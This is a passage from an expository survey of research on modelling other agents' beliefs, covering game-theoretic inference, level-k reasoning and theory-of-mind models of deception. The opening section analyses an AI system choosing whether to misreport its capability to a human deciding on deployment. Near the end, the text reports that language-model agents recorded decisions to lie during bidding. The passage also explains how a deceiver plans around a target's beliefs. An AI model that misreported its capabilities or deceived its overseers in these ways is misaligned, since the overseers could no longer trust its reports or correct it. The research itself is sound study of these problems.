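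Neither game has an equilibrium that matches this outcome. In an equilibrium of the combined model, each player does as well as possible given its own beliefs. The human knows which game is real, so nothing she would do in the imagined one can affect her payoff. An equilibrium can therefore have her deploy the system at random in the imagined game. Foxabbott and colleagues find this counter-intuitive, because the system believes that the imagined game is real and that the human knows it is, so it should expect her to play sensibly.

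If the system expects a random decision whatever it reports, it has no reason to prefer one way of reporting to another. Honest reporting, dishonest reporting and any mixture of the two can then each occur in equilibrium, so the equilibrium concept can't be used to predict what the system will do.

Their alternative cuts the chain of beliefs off at a finite depth and works up from the bottom, with each player responding as well as it can to what it believes about the others. In the example, they assume the system thinks that the human expects honest reports. Such a human would deploy whenever the report was low, so the system's best response is always to report low. The real human foresees this, so she checks the capability herself and deploys only if the report is true.

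This gives a sensible answer, but one that depends on the starting assumption. If the system thought that the human expected it to misreport every time, it would expect her to deploy if it reported high capability, so it would always report high capability. The calculation can't show which starting assumption is right. Foxabbott and colleagues had not yet applied their method to real AI systems, so there is no evidence on which assumption such systems start from.

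### Keeping the estimate up to date

A table of types describes beliefs at one moment, but Bob may later get more clues, someone may move the prize, and Ann may act too. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) accounts for these changes by extending the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that acts in a world it can only partly see. An agent in a POMDP keeps a probability for each possible state of the world and updates it after every observation. In an *interactive* POMDP, the agent keeps a probability for each *interactive state*, which pairs a state of the world with a model of the other agent. The model includes that agent's beliefs, aims and senses.

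Suppose this time that Ann hasn't looked in the boxes and thinks each is equally likely to hold the prize. She must consider four interactive states when Bob walks towards B.

| Prize | Bob's clue | Before | Chance that he walks towards B | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In A | Points to A | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| In A | Points to B | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| In B | Points to A | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
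| In B | Points to B | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

Her probability that the prize is in B rises from 0.50 to 0.74, but her probability that Bob is misled is 0.18 + 0.02, which is still 0.20. She learned a lot about Bob's error from the same walk when she knew where the prize was, but now she learns only about the prize. An agent unsure of both the world and another agent's beliefs has to update the two together, since the same action is evidence about both.

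In the general case, let b(s, m) be Ann's probability that the world is in state s and that m is the right model of Bob. He takes an action a, she observes o, and her new probability for the pair (s′, m′) is

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ_{s, m} b(s, m) Σ_a P(a | m) × P(s′ | s, a) × P(o | s′, a) × P(m′ | m, a, s′)

The sign ∝ means that Ann rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For brevity, the formula leaves out her own action, which can also affect the last three terms. For each pair she thought possible, Ann predicts what Bob would do if m described him, which is P(a | m). The next two terms are the chance that the world then changes to s′ and the chance that she would observe o. The last term is the hardest because Bob has also made an observation, and Ann doesn't know what it was. She therefore goes through everything he might have seen, works out his Bayesian update in each case, and adds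 up the chances of the cases that lead to m′.

The computation needed grows with the depth of modelling and with time. To find P(a | m), Ann has to solve Bob's planning problem for every model of him she considers. If Bob models Ann in turn, each model of him contains several models of her, each with its own problem to solve. With ten candidate models at each level, one level of modelling means 10 problems, two levels mean 100 and three mean 1,000. The number of models also grows over time, because each model splits into one for every observation Bob might have made.

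Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore stop the nesting at a chosen level. The agent at the bottom has only first-order estimates and treats other agents' actions as noise in its surroundings. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call this level 0, so their level 1 is second-order. Alon and colleagues' work on deception builds on this model and adds anomaly detection.

### Reading an adversary's estimate from its actions

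The calculation gets easier when the agent knows the true state of the world and needs to infer only the other agent's belief about it. For instance, a drone knows its own position and may want to estimate where a hostile radar believes it is. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy (2019), in *How to Calibrate your Adversary's Capabilities?*, treat this as *inverse filtering*. A filter is a procedure that updates a belief after each noisy observation. The radar uses one to estimate the drone's position, and the drone uses another to estimate the radar's belief.

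Let x be the drone's true position, π a belief that the radar might have held, and α(π) the drone's probability that the radar held it. The radar makes a new observation, which the drone can't see, and takes an action that the drone sees imperfectly as a. The drone's probability that the radar's belief is now π′ becomes

α′(π′) ∝ P(a | π′) × Σ_π P(y | x) × α(π)

where y is the observation that would have moved the radar from π to π′.

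Ann can use this formula if she again knows that the prize is in A. After walking towards B, Bob gets a second independent clue, also 80 per cent reliable, and turns round towards A. If the clues conflict, he again considers A and B equally likely and is equally likely to walk towards either.

| Bob's two clues | His probability for A | Ann's probability before he turns | Chance that he walks towards A | After he turns |
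|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both point to A | 0.94 | 0.246 | 0.9 | 0.408 |
| One points to each | 0.50 | 0.615 | 0.5 | 0.567 |
| Both point to B | 0.06 | 0.138 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

Most of the 0.615 comes from the chance that Bob was misled the first time and then got a correct clue, which is 0.69 × 0.8, or about 0.55. After he turns, Ann thinks he is most likely undecided. Her probability that he favours the wrong box has dropped from 0.69 to about 0.03.

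The list of possible beliefs can become very long. With two possible clues in each round, there are over a million possible sequences after 20 rounds. Ann's list has only 21 beliefs because only the number of clues for each box matters. If the prize could move between rounds, the order of the clues would matter too, and she could no longer rely on the counts alone. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy suggest tracking a random sample of the possible beliefs instead of the full list.

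Another solution is the *Kalman filter*, the standard method for tracking when the target moves by linear rules and all errors follow a bell curve. The radar's belief is then also a bell curve, and the drone can calculate its width in advance from the known properties of the sensor. The drone only has to estimate the centre, which it can do with its own Kalman filter. Krishnamurthy (2020) notes in *Adversarial Radar Inference* that this takes no more computation than ordinary tracking.

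The drone can estimate the radar's estimate more accurately than the radar can estimate the drone's position. Suppose the drone stays still, and the radar's readings and the drone's observations of the radar's actions all have an error variance of 1. After three readings, the radar's estimate of the position has a variance of 0.33. By the paper's formula, the drone's estimate of the radar's estimate has a variance of 0.19. The drone's variance is lower because the drone knows its own position and is uncertain only about the errors in the radar's readings.

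Finding out how good the radar's sensor is is much harder. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy calculated the lowest variance that an unbiased estimate of the sensor's sensitivity could have. In their four examples, this minimum was 22 to 73 times higher for someone watching the radar's actions than for someone with the radar's own readings. The gap was widest for the most sensitive sensor.

They also consider a case in which neither side knows the fact in question, such as how dangerous an unidentified drone is. The two sides take turns. On its turn, a side measures the target directly, combines the measurement with what it inferred from the other side's last action, and acts on the result. If each measurement has a variance of 1, the error variance of each side's estimate of the target is about 2/k after a large number of turns, k. Someone who measured the target directly every turn would reach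 1/k. Neither figure measures how well one side knows the other's belief.

Watching the other side still leaves the variance twice as high, because in the long run the other side's actions add almost no information. Each side measures directly on only half the turns, and its k/2 measurements alone would give a variance of 2/k. As a side gathers evidence, it gives less weight to each new measurement, so the measurement barely changes what it does. The observer sees that small change through noise that stays the same size and mostly hides it. Without noise, the observer could work out each measurement exactly from the other side's actions, and the variance would again fall as 1/k.

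An observer that never measures the target and relies on the other side's actions does worse still. Krishnamurthy reports that, under the same kind of feedback, its variance falls only in proportion to k^(−1/3), so halving the variance takes eight times as many observations instead of twice as many. Any noise in observing those actions causes this slowdown, so a model that assumes an adversary's actions are observed perfectly can badly overstate how fast one can learn from them.

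Inverse filtering also requires much prior knowledge. The drone has to know how the radar turns its beliefs into actions, and the radar has to know how the drone tends to move. If the radar has to estimate how the drone moves, the drone must estimate that estimate. Krishnamurthy suggests first using Afriat's theorem, a result from economics, to check whether the adversary is maximising anything at all. A shopper who buys one basket when a second is cheaper, and later buys the second when the first is cheaper, can't be following one fixed set of preferences in which more is better. If a record of purchases contains no contradictions of this kind, either between two baskets or across a longer chain of them, some such set of preferences explains it.

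In a conflict, the most important assumption is that the radar doesn't know the drone is probing it. A radar that knew could choose actions to mislead the drone, and the formula doesn't account for this. The guard in the two-route game is this kind of adversary. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy leave such adversaries for later work.

### Learning to estimate beliefs

The methods described so far need somebody to specify how the world works and how the other agent thinks. In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to form higher-order estimates from experience. This was an early attempt to make such estimates practical in games too large for explicit Bayesian updates.

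The agent first learns to estimate the probabilities of the hidden facts from everything it has seen, which gives a first-order estimate. During training, it can look back at what the other player saw and run its own network on those observations to find out what it would have believed in that position. It then learns to predict that belief from its own observations alone, since it will have only these during play. Repeating the process gives higher-order estimates.

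The network represents a belief by a few samples drawn from it, and a small game shows why one sample isn't enough. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and a prize is behind the other. The first player can open a door or listen. Each time it listens, there is a 50 per cent chance that the tiger growls and reveals which door it is behind. A second player hears any growl but can't tell where it came from, and has to predict whether the first player will open a door or keep listening.

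After a growl, the first player is certain which door the tiger is behind, and after silence it considers both doors equally likely. A single sample from its belief is "left" half the time in both cases, so the second player can't learn to tell the two cases apart. Ten samples from the same belief all agree after a growl, but after silence they all agree only about once in 500 times. In the experiments, agents trained on ten samples learned to predict the first player, and agents trained on one sample failed. The result was the same when a third player had to predict the second, which required a third-order estimate.

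The main test was Running with Scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors played on a grid. Two players collect rocks, paper and scissors, and each sees only a small area around itself. At the end, their collections are scored against each other, so a player does well by working out what its opponent is collecting and then collecting whatever beats it.

Agents that learned to estimate the hidden collections beat agents that had the same architecture but didn't estimate them. They also beat agents that learned to predict the opponent's actions and observations in full. In a group of three agents with second-order estimates and three with only first-order ones, the second-order agents earned more. This advantage disappeared when they trained on one sample at a time.

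These results are for one competitive game and a toy problem. Moreno and colleagues told the networks which hidden facts to track and did not study how well the agents would cope with unfamiliar opponents. As with interactive POMDPs, the computation their method needs grows rapidly with each further order of belief, by a factor of about 20 with two players and ten samples.

### Inferring mistaken beliefs from behaviour

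Sometimes a bystander wants to know what the agents believe. A traffic planner, for example, may see two cars hold each other up and wonder why. Perhaps neither driver wants to change lanes, or both do and each has misjudged what the other wants.

Standard methods for inferring drivers' aims from their movements can't show what each driver believes about the other's aim, because they assume that the drivers know one another's aims. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, each driver finds an equilibrium of the game defined by its own aim and its guess at the other's aim, then drives its own part of that equilibrium. The observer looks for the aims and guesses that best reproduce both cars' movements. Its estimates of the guesses are second-order beliefs, because they are about what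 each driver believes.

In 64 simulations, two cars wanted the same lane, and the error in each car's belief about what the other wanted was varied. When both beliefs were right, the lane change went smoothly. With moderate errors, the change could still succeed, though some of the manoeuvres were aggressive. Large errors often led to deadlock. In between, some pairs got stuck for a while and then resolved the deadlock.

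Khan and colleagues then applied their method to one of these temporary deadlocks as it unfolded. At first the method wrongly concluded that each car thought the other was aiming for the middle of the road, which would have explained the deadlock. When the second car began to change lanes, the estimate of that car's belief quickly moved to the correct value. The estimate of the first car's belief moved in the right direction but never reached the true value. By then the cars had separated, and what the first car believed about the second no longer affected how it drove.

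The early error reflects a general difficulty. The search makes small changes that improve the fit, so it can get stuck at an explanation that no small change improves. Khan and colleagues prove that this risk exists even in very simple games. In their example, two candidate explanations have errors of 0.06 and 0.60, and the explanation halfway between them has an error of 0.40. This is higher than the average of the two, so the errors don't form a single bowl that is sure to lead the search to the best explanation.

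Khan and colleagues also report that their method fits the behaviour better than the standard one when the agents misjudge each other badly. But the standard method is a special case of theirs in which every agent's guesses are right, so theirs can always fit at least as well if the search finds the best answer. A better fit alone therefore doesn't show that it has found the true beliefs. The simulations are stronger evidence because the true beliefs are known. They wouldn't be known on a real road, where a car that hangs back because its driver has misjudged the other driver may look just like one whose driver is content to stay in lane.

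## How many levels of belief are worth computing?

Reasoning about beliefs has no natural stopping point. In the two-route game, the mover should enter an open short route only if the guard opens safe ones often enough. The guard's choice depends on how often it expects the mover to enter, which depends on what it thinks the mover expects of the guard, and so on. Harsanyi's types can describe the whole chain in a few rows, but only if the players already agree on the rows. An agent that works up the chain one level at a time must stop somewhere, because each further level multiplies its planning, as in the interactive POMDP.

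Stopping early does no harm if the remaining levels would hardly change what the agent does. Whether they would depends on the game.

### When fifty confirmations are not enough

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) introduces a game in which no finite number of levels of belief has the same effect as common knowledge. The payoffs and odds below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, except for the 1 per cent chance of losing a message, which is added here to make the sums concrete.

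Ann and Bob each choose A or B. A is the right choice with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49, and only Ann knows which is right.

| | Both choose A | Both choose B | They choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is right | 2 each | 0 each | −4 for whoever chose B, 0 for the other |
| B is right | 0 each | 2 each | −4 for whoever chose B, 0 for the other |

If they couldn't communicate, they would do best to choose A every time, for an average of 1.02 each. If the right choice were common knowledge, they could get 2 every time.

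When B is right, Ann's computer automatically sends Bob an email. His computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email gets lost, which takes 100 emails on average. Ann and Bob then each see how many emails their own computer sent before they choose.

If Bob's computer has sent nothing, then either A is right, or B is right and Ann's first message got lost. The odds are 0.51 to 0.49 × 0.01, so Bob is 99 per cent sure that A is right, and he chooses A.

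Now suppose Ann's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. She knows that B is right. Either her message got lost, which had a probability of 0.01, or it arrived and Bob's confirmation got lost, which had a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The probability that Bob received nothing and will choose A is therefore 50.3 per cent. Even if he were certain to choose B if the message arrived, choosing B would give Ann an average of 0.503 × (−4) + 0.497 × 2 = −1.02. Choosing A gives her 0, so she chooses A.

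Bob is in the same position if his computer has sent one confirmation and received nothing since. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that Ann never got it, in which case she chooses A, so he does too. The same argument applies to every further message. After 50 messages each, they both know that B is right, know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels, but they still choose A. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* concludes more generally that predictions under common knowledge can differ sharply from predictions just short of it, so a model that assumes common knowledge may be a poor guide to players who nearly have it.

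The "sharp discontinuity" this 2022 text describes remains even if the connection improves. If each message gets lost with probability ε, the sender of the last message believes it was lost with probability 1/(2 − ε), which is always more than one half.

The trouble comes from these probabilities rather than from the number of levels. With these payoffs, choosing B is worthwhile only if you are more than two-thirds sure that the other will choose B too, and the sender of an unanswered message is always less than half sure. The confirmations create this doubt. If Bob's computer sent none, Ann would be 99 per cent sure that he had her message. Both could then choose B whenever it arrived, and their average payoffs would be 1.97 and 1.99, despite far fewer levels of knowledge.

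*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reaches a similar result by adding a mediator who informs both players. With the payoffs above and messages that get lost independently, the players can then coordinate on B as long as messages fail less than one time in three. If the penalty for choosing B alone were 1 instead of 4, a player would need to be only one-third sure that the other would choose B, and even the original exchange of emails would let them coordinate.

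Computer scientists know a stricter version of the problem, in which two generals must attack together but can communicate only by unreliable messenger. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates a theorem, proved by Halpern and Moses in 1990, that generals who attack only together must have common knowledge of the attack when it happens. No number of messages can create that common knowledge. But the theorem applies only to generals who accept no risk of attacking alone. A general who accepts a 1 per cent risk can attack after sending a single message, just as Ann can choose B.

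### When the chain closes by itself

The regress is much easier to handle in some games about continuous quantities, such as a position or a price. *Linear-quadratic Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Hambly, Xu and Yang, 2023) studies two players who both influence a quantity that neither can observe exactly. The paper is motivated by negotiations such as those between a mining company and a government over extraction rights whose value changes over time.

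Suppose the company estimates the value at $100 million, and its errors have a standard deviation of $3 million. The government has its own estimate, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of $4 million. The company doesn't know the government's estimate, but it knows that this is the true value plus the government's error. The true value is in turn the company's estimate minus the company's error. In millions of dollars, then,

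government's estimate = 100 − company's error + government's error

Both errors average zero, and their variances add up to 9 + 16 = 25. The company's second-order estimate is therefore a bell curve centred on $100 million with a standard deviation of $5 million.

The government reasons the same way and gets a bell curve of the same width around its own estimate. Since the company knows this, it needs no new information for its third-order or higher estimates. Hambly and colleagues say the chain stops at the second step, because the second-order belief is a publicly known function of the first-order one.

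The players then learn from each other's actions. If the government's offer reveals that its estimate was $105 million, the company gives that figure a weight of 9/25 and moves to $101.8 million. The government gives the company's figure a weight of 16/25 and also arrives at $101.8 million. After that, their errors are correlated, but both can calculate the correlation. An earlier solution to a similar game did not account for what the actions reveal, and Hambly and colleagues show that its formulas are self-contradictory as a result.

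The result holds under these conditions:

- The unknown quantity changes by linear rules, the players' costs are quadratic, and all the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve.
- Each player's private signals carry some information about every part of the unknown quantity.
- Each player sees the other's past actions.
- Each player acts by a linear rule on its own best estimate, and the other knows the rule.
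- Both know all the parameters of the model, including the size of each other's initial errors.

These conditions are hard to meet in a real negotiation, and they rule out much of what makes an adversary dangerous. A deceiver expects its target to be wrong in a particular direction. Under these conditions, neither player ever expects that of the other, because when it acts, its best guess at the other's estimate is its own estimate.

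### Cutting the chain off

The regress returns if the players can't see each other's actions. *Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2025) follows it step by step in a linear-quadratic game of this kind, in which one player tries to minimise a cost and the other to maximise it. The analysis starts with a maximiser that does nothing. The minimiser's best response is to estimate the state of the system with a Kalman filter and act on the estimate. The maximiser's best response is then to track the state and the minimiser's estimate of it. The minimiser must then track the state and everything the maximiser tracks. If the state consists of two numbers, the players track two numbers, then four, then six, and so on.

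In simulations of a worked example and 1,000 randomly generated games, however, the cost settled after a few rounds. The later belief states were very hard for either player to influence or observe, so tracking them brought almost no benefit.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the cost always settles. The state in each of the random games was a single number. To keep the cost finite, Guan, Shames and Summers also had to penalise the maximiser's actions heavily, 7.5 times as heavily as the minimiser's in the worked example. The penalty limits how much the maximiser can do, so the minimiser has less reason to study its beliefs.

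A year later they turned this observation into an assumption in *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026). Each player tracks only one estimate of the state, stops at second-order estimates, and assumes that the other's estimate is, on average, the same as its own. An algorithm works forward in time to find the best way of estimating given the players' strategies, then backward to find the best strategies given those estimates. It repeats these steps until the strategies and the estimation method are consistent with each other.

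| | Does each player see the other's actions? | What each player tracks | What ends the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hambly and colleagues | Yes | One estimate of the state | It follows from the conditions |
| Guan, Shames and Summers (2025) | No | More with every round | Nothing, but later levels hardly change the cost |
| Guan, Shames and Summers (2026) | No | One estimate of the state | An assumption |

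The 2026 paper thus assumes something that Hambly and colleagues could derive, but their derivation does not work in its setting. Guan, Shames and Summers call this their most restrictive assumption. They also consider only linear strategies, which they acknowledge are not generally the best ones when the players have different information. They therefore compute an approximate equilibrium, and a player might be able to do better with a more complicated strategy.

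### Simulated players of different depths

Control theorists ask how much a player loses by stopping early against an opponent that plays well. Another approach is to pit agents of different depths against each other and see which wins. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) did this with four zero-sum games in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* One was rock-paper-scissors, and two were variants with five actions. Each action was beaten by exactly one other in the first variant and by two others in the second. In the fourth game, Limited Bidding, each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and bids one per round. The higher token wins the round, and no token can be used twice.

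The simplest agent, with only first-order estimates, expects its opponent to repeat its past moves, so if Bob has been playing paper, Ann plays scissors. An agent with second-order estimates puts itself in its opponent's place. Bob realises that Ann will expect paper, so he plays rock. With third-order estimates, Ann foresees this and plays paper. De Weerd and colleagues tested agents with up to fifth-order estimates, which they call fourth-order theory of mind.

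An agent doesn't always reason as deeply as it can. It keeps a confidence score for each level of reasoning. The score falls when that level mispredicts the opponent, and rises only when the level predicts correctly and no lower level would have. Agents also differ in learning speed, which sets how much weight they give to the latest game.

| Deeper agent against one a level below | Result in the four games |
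|---|---|
| Second-order against first-order | Clear advantage |
| Third-order against second-order | Clear advantage in most cases, though usually a slightly smaller one |
| Fourth-order against third-order | Small advantage, and sometimes a loss |
| Fifth-order against fourth-order | Almost none; except in Limited Bidding, the faster learner tended to win |

The gains faded at the same point in the game with five actions, so the three possible moves in rock-paper-scissors don't explain the limit by themselves. The advantages were smaller overall in the game in which two actions beat each move, because an opponent with two equally good replies is harder to predict.

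De Weerd and colleagues trace the limit to the shallower agent's reaction. In a match between agents with third-order and fourth-order estimates, both start by playing simply, and each finds that it can predict the other with second-order estimates. As both begin to exploit this, those predictions fail and third-order ones succeed, so both move up again. The shallower agent then can't predict the deeper one at any level, so it loses confidence in all its models and goes back to playing simply. When the deeper agent moves down to exploit this, the shallower one can predict it again and moves back up. These constant changes unintentionally make the shallower agent hard to predict.

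The exact limit may therefore depend on how these agents gain and lose confidence. In rock-paper-scissors, agents seemed to gain more from remembering more of the opponent's past moves than from modelling its beliefs, though not in Limited Bidding, a more complex game.

### Unpredictable surroundings

A later experiment by the same researchers mixed cooperation and competition (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022, *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*). Three players stand on a board of coloured tiles and need chips of the right colours to move to their goals. Two players each offer the third a trade at the same time, and the third accepts the better offer or neither. Everyone can see the board, the chips and the goals. A player earns 50 points for reaching its goal, loses 10 for each tile it falls short, and gets 5 for each unused chip.

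An agent with only first-order estimates learns from experience which offers the third player accepts. After 1,000 practice games on the same board with the same goals, it gained 14.8 points from trade against a rival of the same kind. An agent with second-order estimates gained 16.8. When the board, chips and goals changed every game, the first-order agent gained nothing and the second-order agent gained 22.

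There are about 300 quadrillion possible boards, so the simplest agent, which learns about each board separately, will almost never see one it has seen before. It kept asking for all the third player's chips and offering none of its own. An agent that understands what the third player wants can work out an acceptable offer on any board. But the gap between the two agents is partly because the simplest one couldn't generalise from board to board. An agent that could would probably have done better, even without attributing goals to anybody.

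This finding is compatible with the earlier one that modelling opponents is less valuable when they are unpredictable. When the board changes, past behaviour becomes a poor guide, but a player can still see the other player's aims. Knowing those aims, even perfectly, doesn't make an opponent easy to predict if it has two equally good moves.

Third-order and fourth-order estimates brought further, smaller gains in all three versions of the game that de Weerd and colleagues tried, and fifth-order estimates brought none. On the unchanging board, the third-order and fourth-order gains appeared only when the rival also modelled others. Much of the benefit went to the third player, who gained 21.4 points when both rivals had only first-order estimates and 28.1 when both had third-order estimates. The rivals gained about 15 points each in the first case and 14.4 in the second. With third-order estimates,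 each had to outbid a rival that it expected to make a good offer. Each competitor can therefore benefit from adding a level of reasoning, yet be no better off once both have added it.

### How deeply people reason

Economists often measure depth of reasoning with *level-k* models. A level-0 player does not think about others, and a level-k player chooses the best response to level k − 1 players. A common test is a guessing game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 guesses average 50, level 1 guesses 33, level 2 guesses 22 and level 3 guesses 15. Someone who continues this reasoning indefinitely guesses 0, which is the equilibrium.

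*Cognitive hierarchy* models are similar, except that each player expects the others to be spread over all the lower levels. De Weerd and colleagues report that Camerer and colleagues fitted such models to a range of one-shot games and estimated that people take 1.5 steps of reasoning on average. The models were also consistent with players' accounts of their reasoning, their response times and where they looked. Wright and Leyton-Brown put the average closer to 0.5. Some players took more than two steps, which corresponds roughly to third-order estimates, but few fitted the description of a higher-level player well.

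Groups that average 0.5 and 1.5 steps of reasoning call for fairly similar guesses. If the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice in these models, the average guess in a large group that averages 1.5 steps should be about 33.5, so the best guess is 22. In a large group that averages 0.5 steps, the best guess is 29. In both cases 0 is a poor guess, even though unlimited reasoning rules out every other number.

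People do sometimes reason through more levels of belief. When they search for an object hidden in one of four boxes, they tend to avoid the most conspicuous box. De Weerd and colleagues interpret this as a sign that searchers believe the hider expects them to look there first, which would be a third-order estimate.

Shallow reasoning can even be an advantage. Suppose that in the email game a level-0 player chooses B whenever they know that B is right. A level-1 Ann then chooses A only if she has received no confirmation, since Bob may have received nothing. Each further level extends this doubt by one message. Two level-2 players therefore both choose B whenever the first three messages arrive, which happens 97 per cent of the time when B is right. They average more than 1.9 each, while players who follow the argument all the way get 1.02. After 50 messages each, players would have to reason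 through about 100 steps to reach the equilibrium, far more than any of these estimates suggest people take.

### One level above the opponent

A level-k strategy is the best response to level k − 1, but it can do badly against other strategies. If everyone else in a large guessing game is at level 1 and guesses 33, the winning guess is 22. A level-4 player guesses 10 and loses, because 33 is closer to 22.

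Overestimating an opponent's level of reasoning can also turn a win into a loss. Suppose Bob has been playing paper in rock-paper-scissors, and Ann, who expects him to play it again, is about to play scissors. If Bob reasons one level above her, he plays rock and wins. If he credits her with two more levels than she has, he expects paper and plays scissors, which is a draw. If he credits her with four more, he expects rock, plays paper and loses.

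The simulations fit this. On the unchanging board, an agent facing a rival with only first-order estimates gained 2 points by adding second-order estimates and nothing by adding higher orders. Agents that could reason more deeply did no worse there, because they could learn to use a lower level when it predicted their rival better. The ability to reason deeply is therefore useful mainly because it lets an agent handle more kinds of opponent. An agent that can form fourth-order estimates can respond to opponents with first-, second- or third-order ones, but it still has to find out which kind it faces.

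An agent can estimate its opponent's level by comparing what each level predicts with what the opponent does, as de Weerd and colleagues' agents do. These agents credit the opponent with a higher level only when the lower ones fail to predict its behaviour, which makes them less likely to overestimate it. But the opponent may be adjusting in the same way, so the right level can change during play. If the opponent reasons at the agent's own level or above, none of the agent's models will fit, and the agent can't get one level ahead with the levels it has.

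## How does knowing what another believes make deception possible?

A man selling a used car knows that the engine is worn and that nobody has serviced the car for years. A buyer asks whether it has been serviced every year. The seller knows she thinks regular servicing keeps an engine sound, so he expects that "yes" would lead her to conclude that this engine is sound, and "no" would not. If he cares only about the sale and expects her to believe him, he will lie.

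In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues programmed software agents to reason this way, though about abstract statements instead of cars. The deceiver starts with a list of what the target believes, simulates the effect of each possible answer, and looks for one that leads the target to the conclusion the deceiver wants. They argue that an agent with no model of the target's mind can mislead the target by accident but can't deceive it.

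### What a planned deception needs

| What the deceiver estimates | In the car sale | Order of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What the target believes now | She doesn't know the service history, and thinks regular servicing keeps an engine sound | Second |
| How the act will change that belief | "Yes" will convince her that the engine is sound | Second, or third if she asks herself why he said it |
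| What the target will then do | She will pay the asking price | Second, together with an estimate of what she wants |
| Whether the target suspects | She doesn't think that he knows of a fault and is hiding it | Third |

The last estimate is third-order because suspicion is itself a second-order estimate. The buyer is suspicious if she thinks the seller knows something he isn't telling her, and the seller has to estimate whether she thinks so. Every order goes up by one when the false belief is about a belief. For example, the pedestrian who stares at her phone to make a driver brake needs a third-order estimate just to know what he thinks she has seen.

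A hoverfly misleads birds without knowing what they believe. It is harmless, but it has the yellow and black stripes of a wasp, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps leave it alone. It has these stripes because its ancestors survived more often the more they looked like wasps. Such mimicry is therefore not deception in the sense used here. It is also much less flexible, since a species needs many generations to change its stripes, while a seller who notices that the buyer is suspicious can change his story at once. Language models seem closer to the seller in this respect, since in *Evolving Deception* (2026) agents built on them often recorded a decision to lie before making a bid.

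In Sarkadi and colleagues' model, the deceiver estimates its chance of success by multiplying three numbers: how far the target trusts it, how well it can judge that trust, and how confident it is in its model of the target's beliefs. In their example these are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, which gives about 0.26. The deceiver in this example is cautious and lies only if the result is at least 0.75, so it tells the truth.

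However, the target is sceptical and believes what it hears only if its trust is at least 0.75. It takes the honest answer for a lie and believes the opposite. In the car sale, the seller would admit that nobody has serviced the car, and the buyer would conclude that somebody has and that the engine is sound. A more reckless seller, who lies whenever the estimate is at least 0.25, would say "yes", and the buyer would reach the right conclusion by disbelieving him.

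Sarkadi and colleagues infer that sceptical agents can end up giving themselves the false beliefs a deceiver wants them to have. But this buyer's scepticism is rather crude, because she never asks why a seller would invent a fault in his own car. If she considered his aims, she would believe an admission that costs him money. The seller doesn't know that she reverses whatever he says. If he did, he could mislead her on purpose by telling the truth. Sarkadi and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of double bluff requires a higher order of theory of mind than their agents have.

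### Hiding the truth and pointing to a falsehood

A deceiver can hide a fact by giving the target nothing to infer it from, or fake one by producing evidence for something false. By the definition used here, hiding counts as deception only when the target already holds a false belief and the hider acts to preserve it. Researchers who study deceptive movement usually count both hiding and faking as deception.

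*The Eater and the Mover Game* (Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues, 2023) compares the two. A Mover walks across a grid to one of two piles of bananas. After each step, an Eater eats one banana from either pile or half a banana from each. The game ends when the Mover reaches its pile, and the Mover wants as much of that pile left as possible. The Eater sees every step but doesn't know which pile the Mover wants.

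Suppose both piles are four rows ahead of the Mover, one of them two columns to the left and the other two columns to the right. The Mover wants the left one. A step forward doesn't reveal this, because it brings the Mover closer to both piles, but a step to the left brings it closer to the left pile and further from the right one.

| Mover's path | Bananas the Eater takes from the Mover's pile |
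|---|---|
| Forward four, then left two (hides the goal) | 4 |
| Left two, then forward four (reveals the goal early) | 5 |
| Right one, forward four, then left three (fakes the other goal) | 4.5 |

If the Eater knew which pile to eat from, it would eat 6 bananas on either of the two shorter paths. Hiding the goal for as long as possible saves the Mover 2 bananas, because the Eater splits each of the first four bananas between the piles.

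The figures depend on the Eater's strategy, which is to get the best result it can guarantee whichever pile is the right one. When a step points to one pile, the Eater eats from that pile. After a step forward, it adds the number of bananas already gone from each pile to the number of steps the Mover would still need to reach that pile. It then eats from the pile with the lower total, or from both if the totals are equal. The Mover's feint to the right leads the Eater to eat two bananas from the wrong pile. As a result, the Mover loses half a banana less during its steps forward, but it has to take one more step to the left at the end, which loses it a whole banana.

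Rostobaya and colleagues prove that against this Eater, a feint never leaves the Mover better off than not feinting. In their example, the Mover loses 4 bananas by hiding the goal, 5 by revealing it early, and 6 by feinting.

Faking fails here because the Eater prepares for both piles and never estimates which is more likely, so it has no belief for a feint to distort. Hiding still works because even the most careful Eater can't use information it doesn't have. The Eater's caution does sometimes leave it with fewer bananas. From one starting point, a version that splits its eating after every forward step would take 7 bananas instead of 6 if the Mover wanted one of the piles, but only 1.5 instead of 3 if it wanted the other.

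An opponent that acts on probabilities is easier to influence. Red acted this way in the graph-traversal game, and Blue gained by sometimes starting along the route to its other goal.

### Lies about intentions

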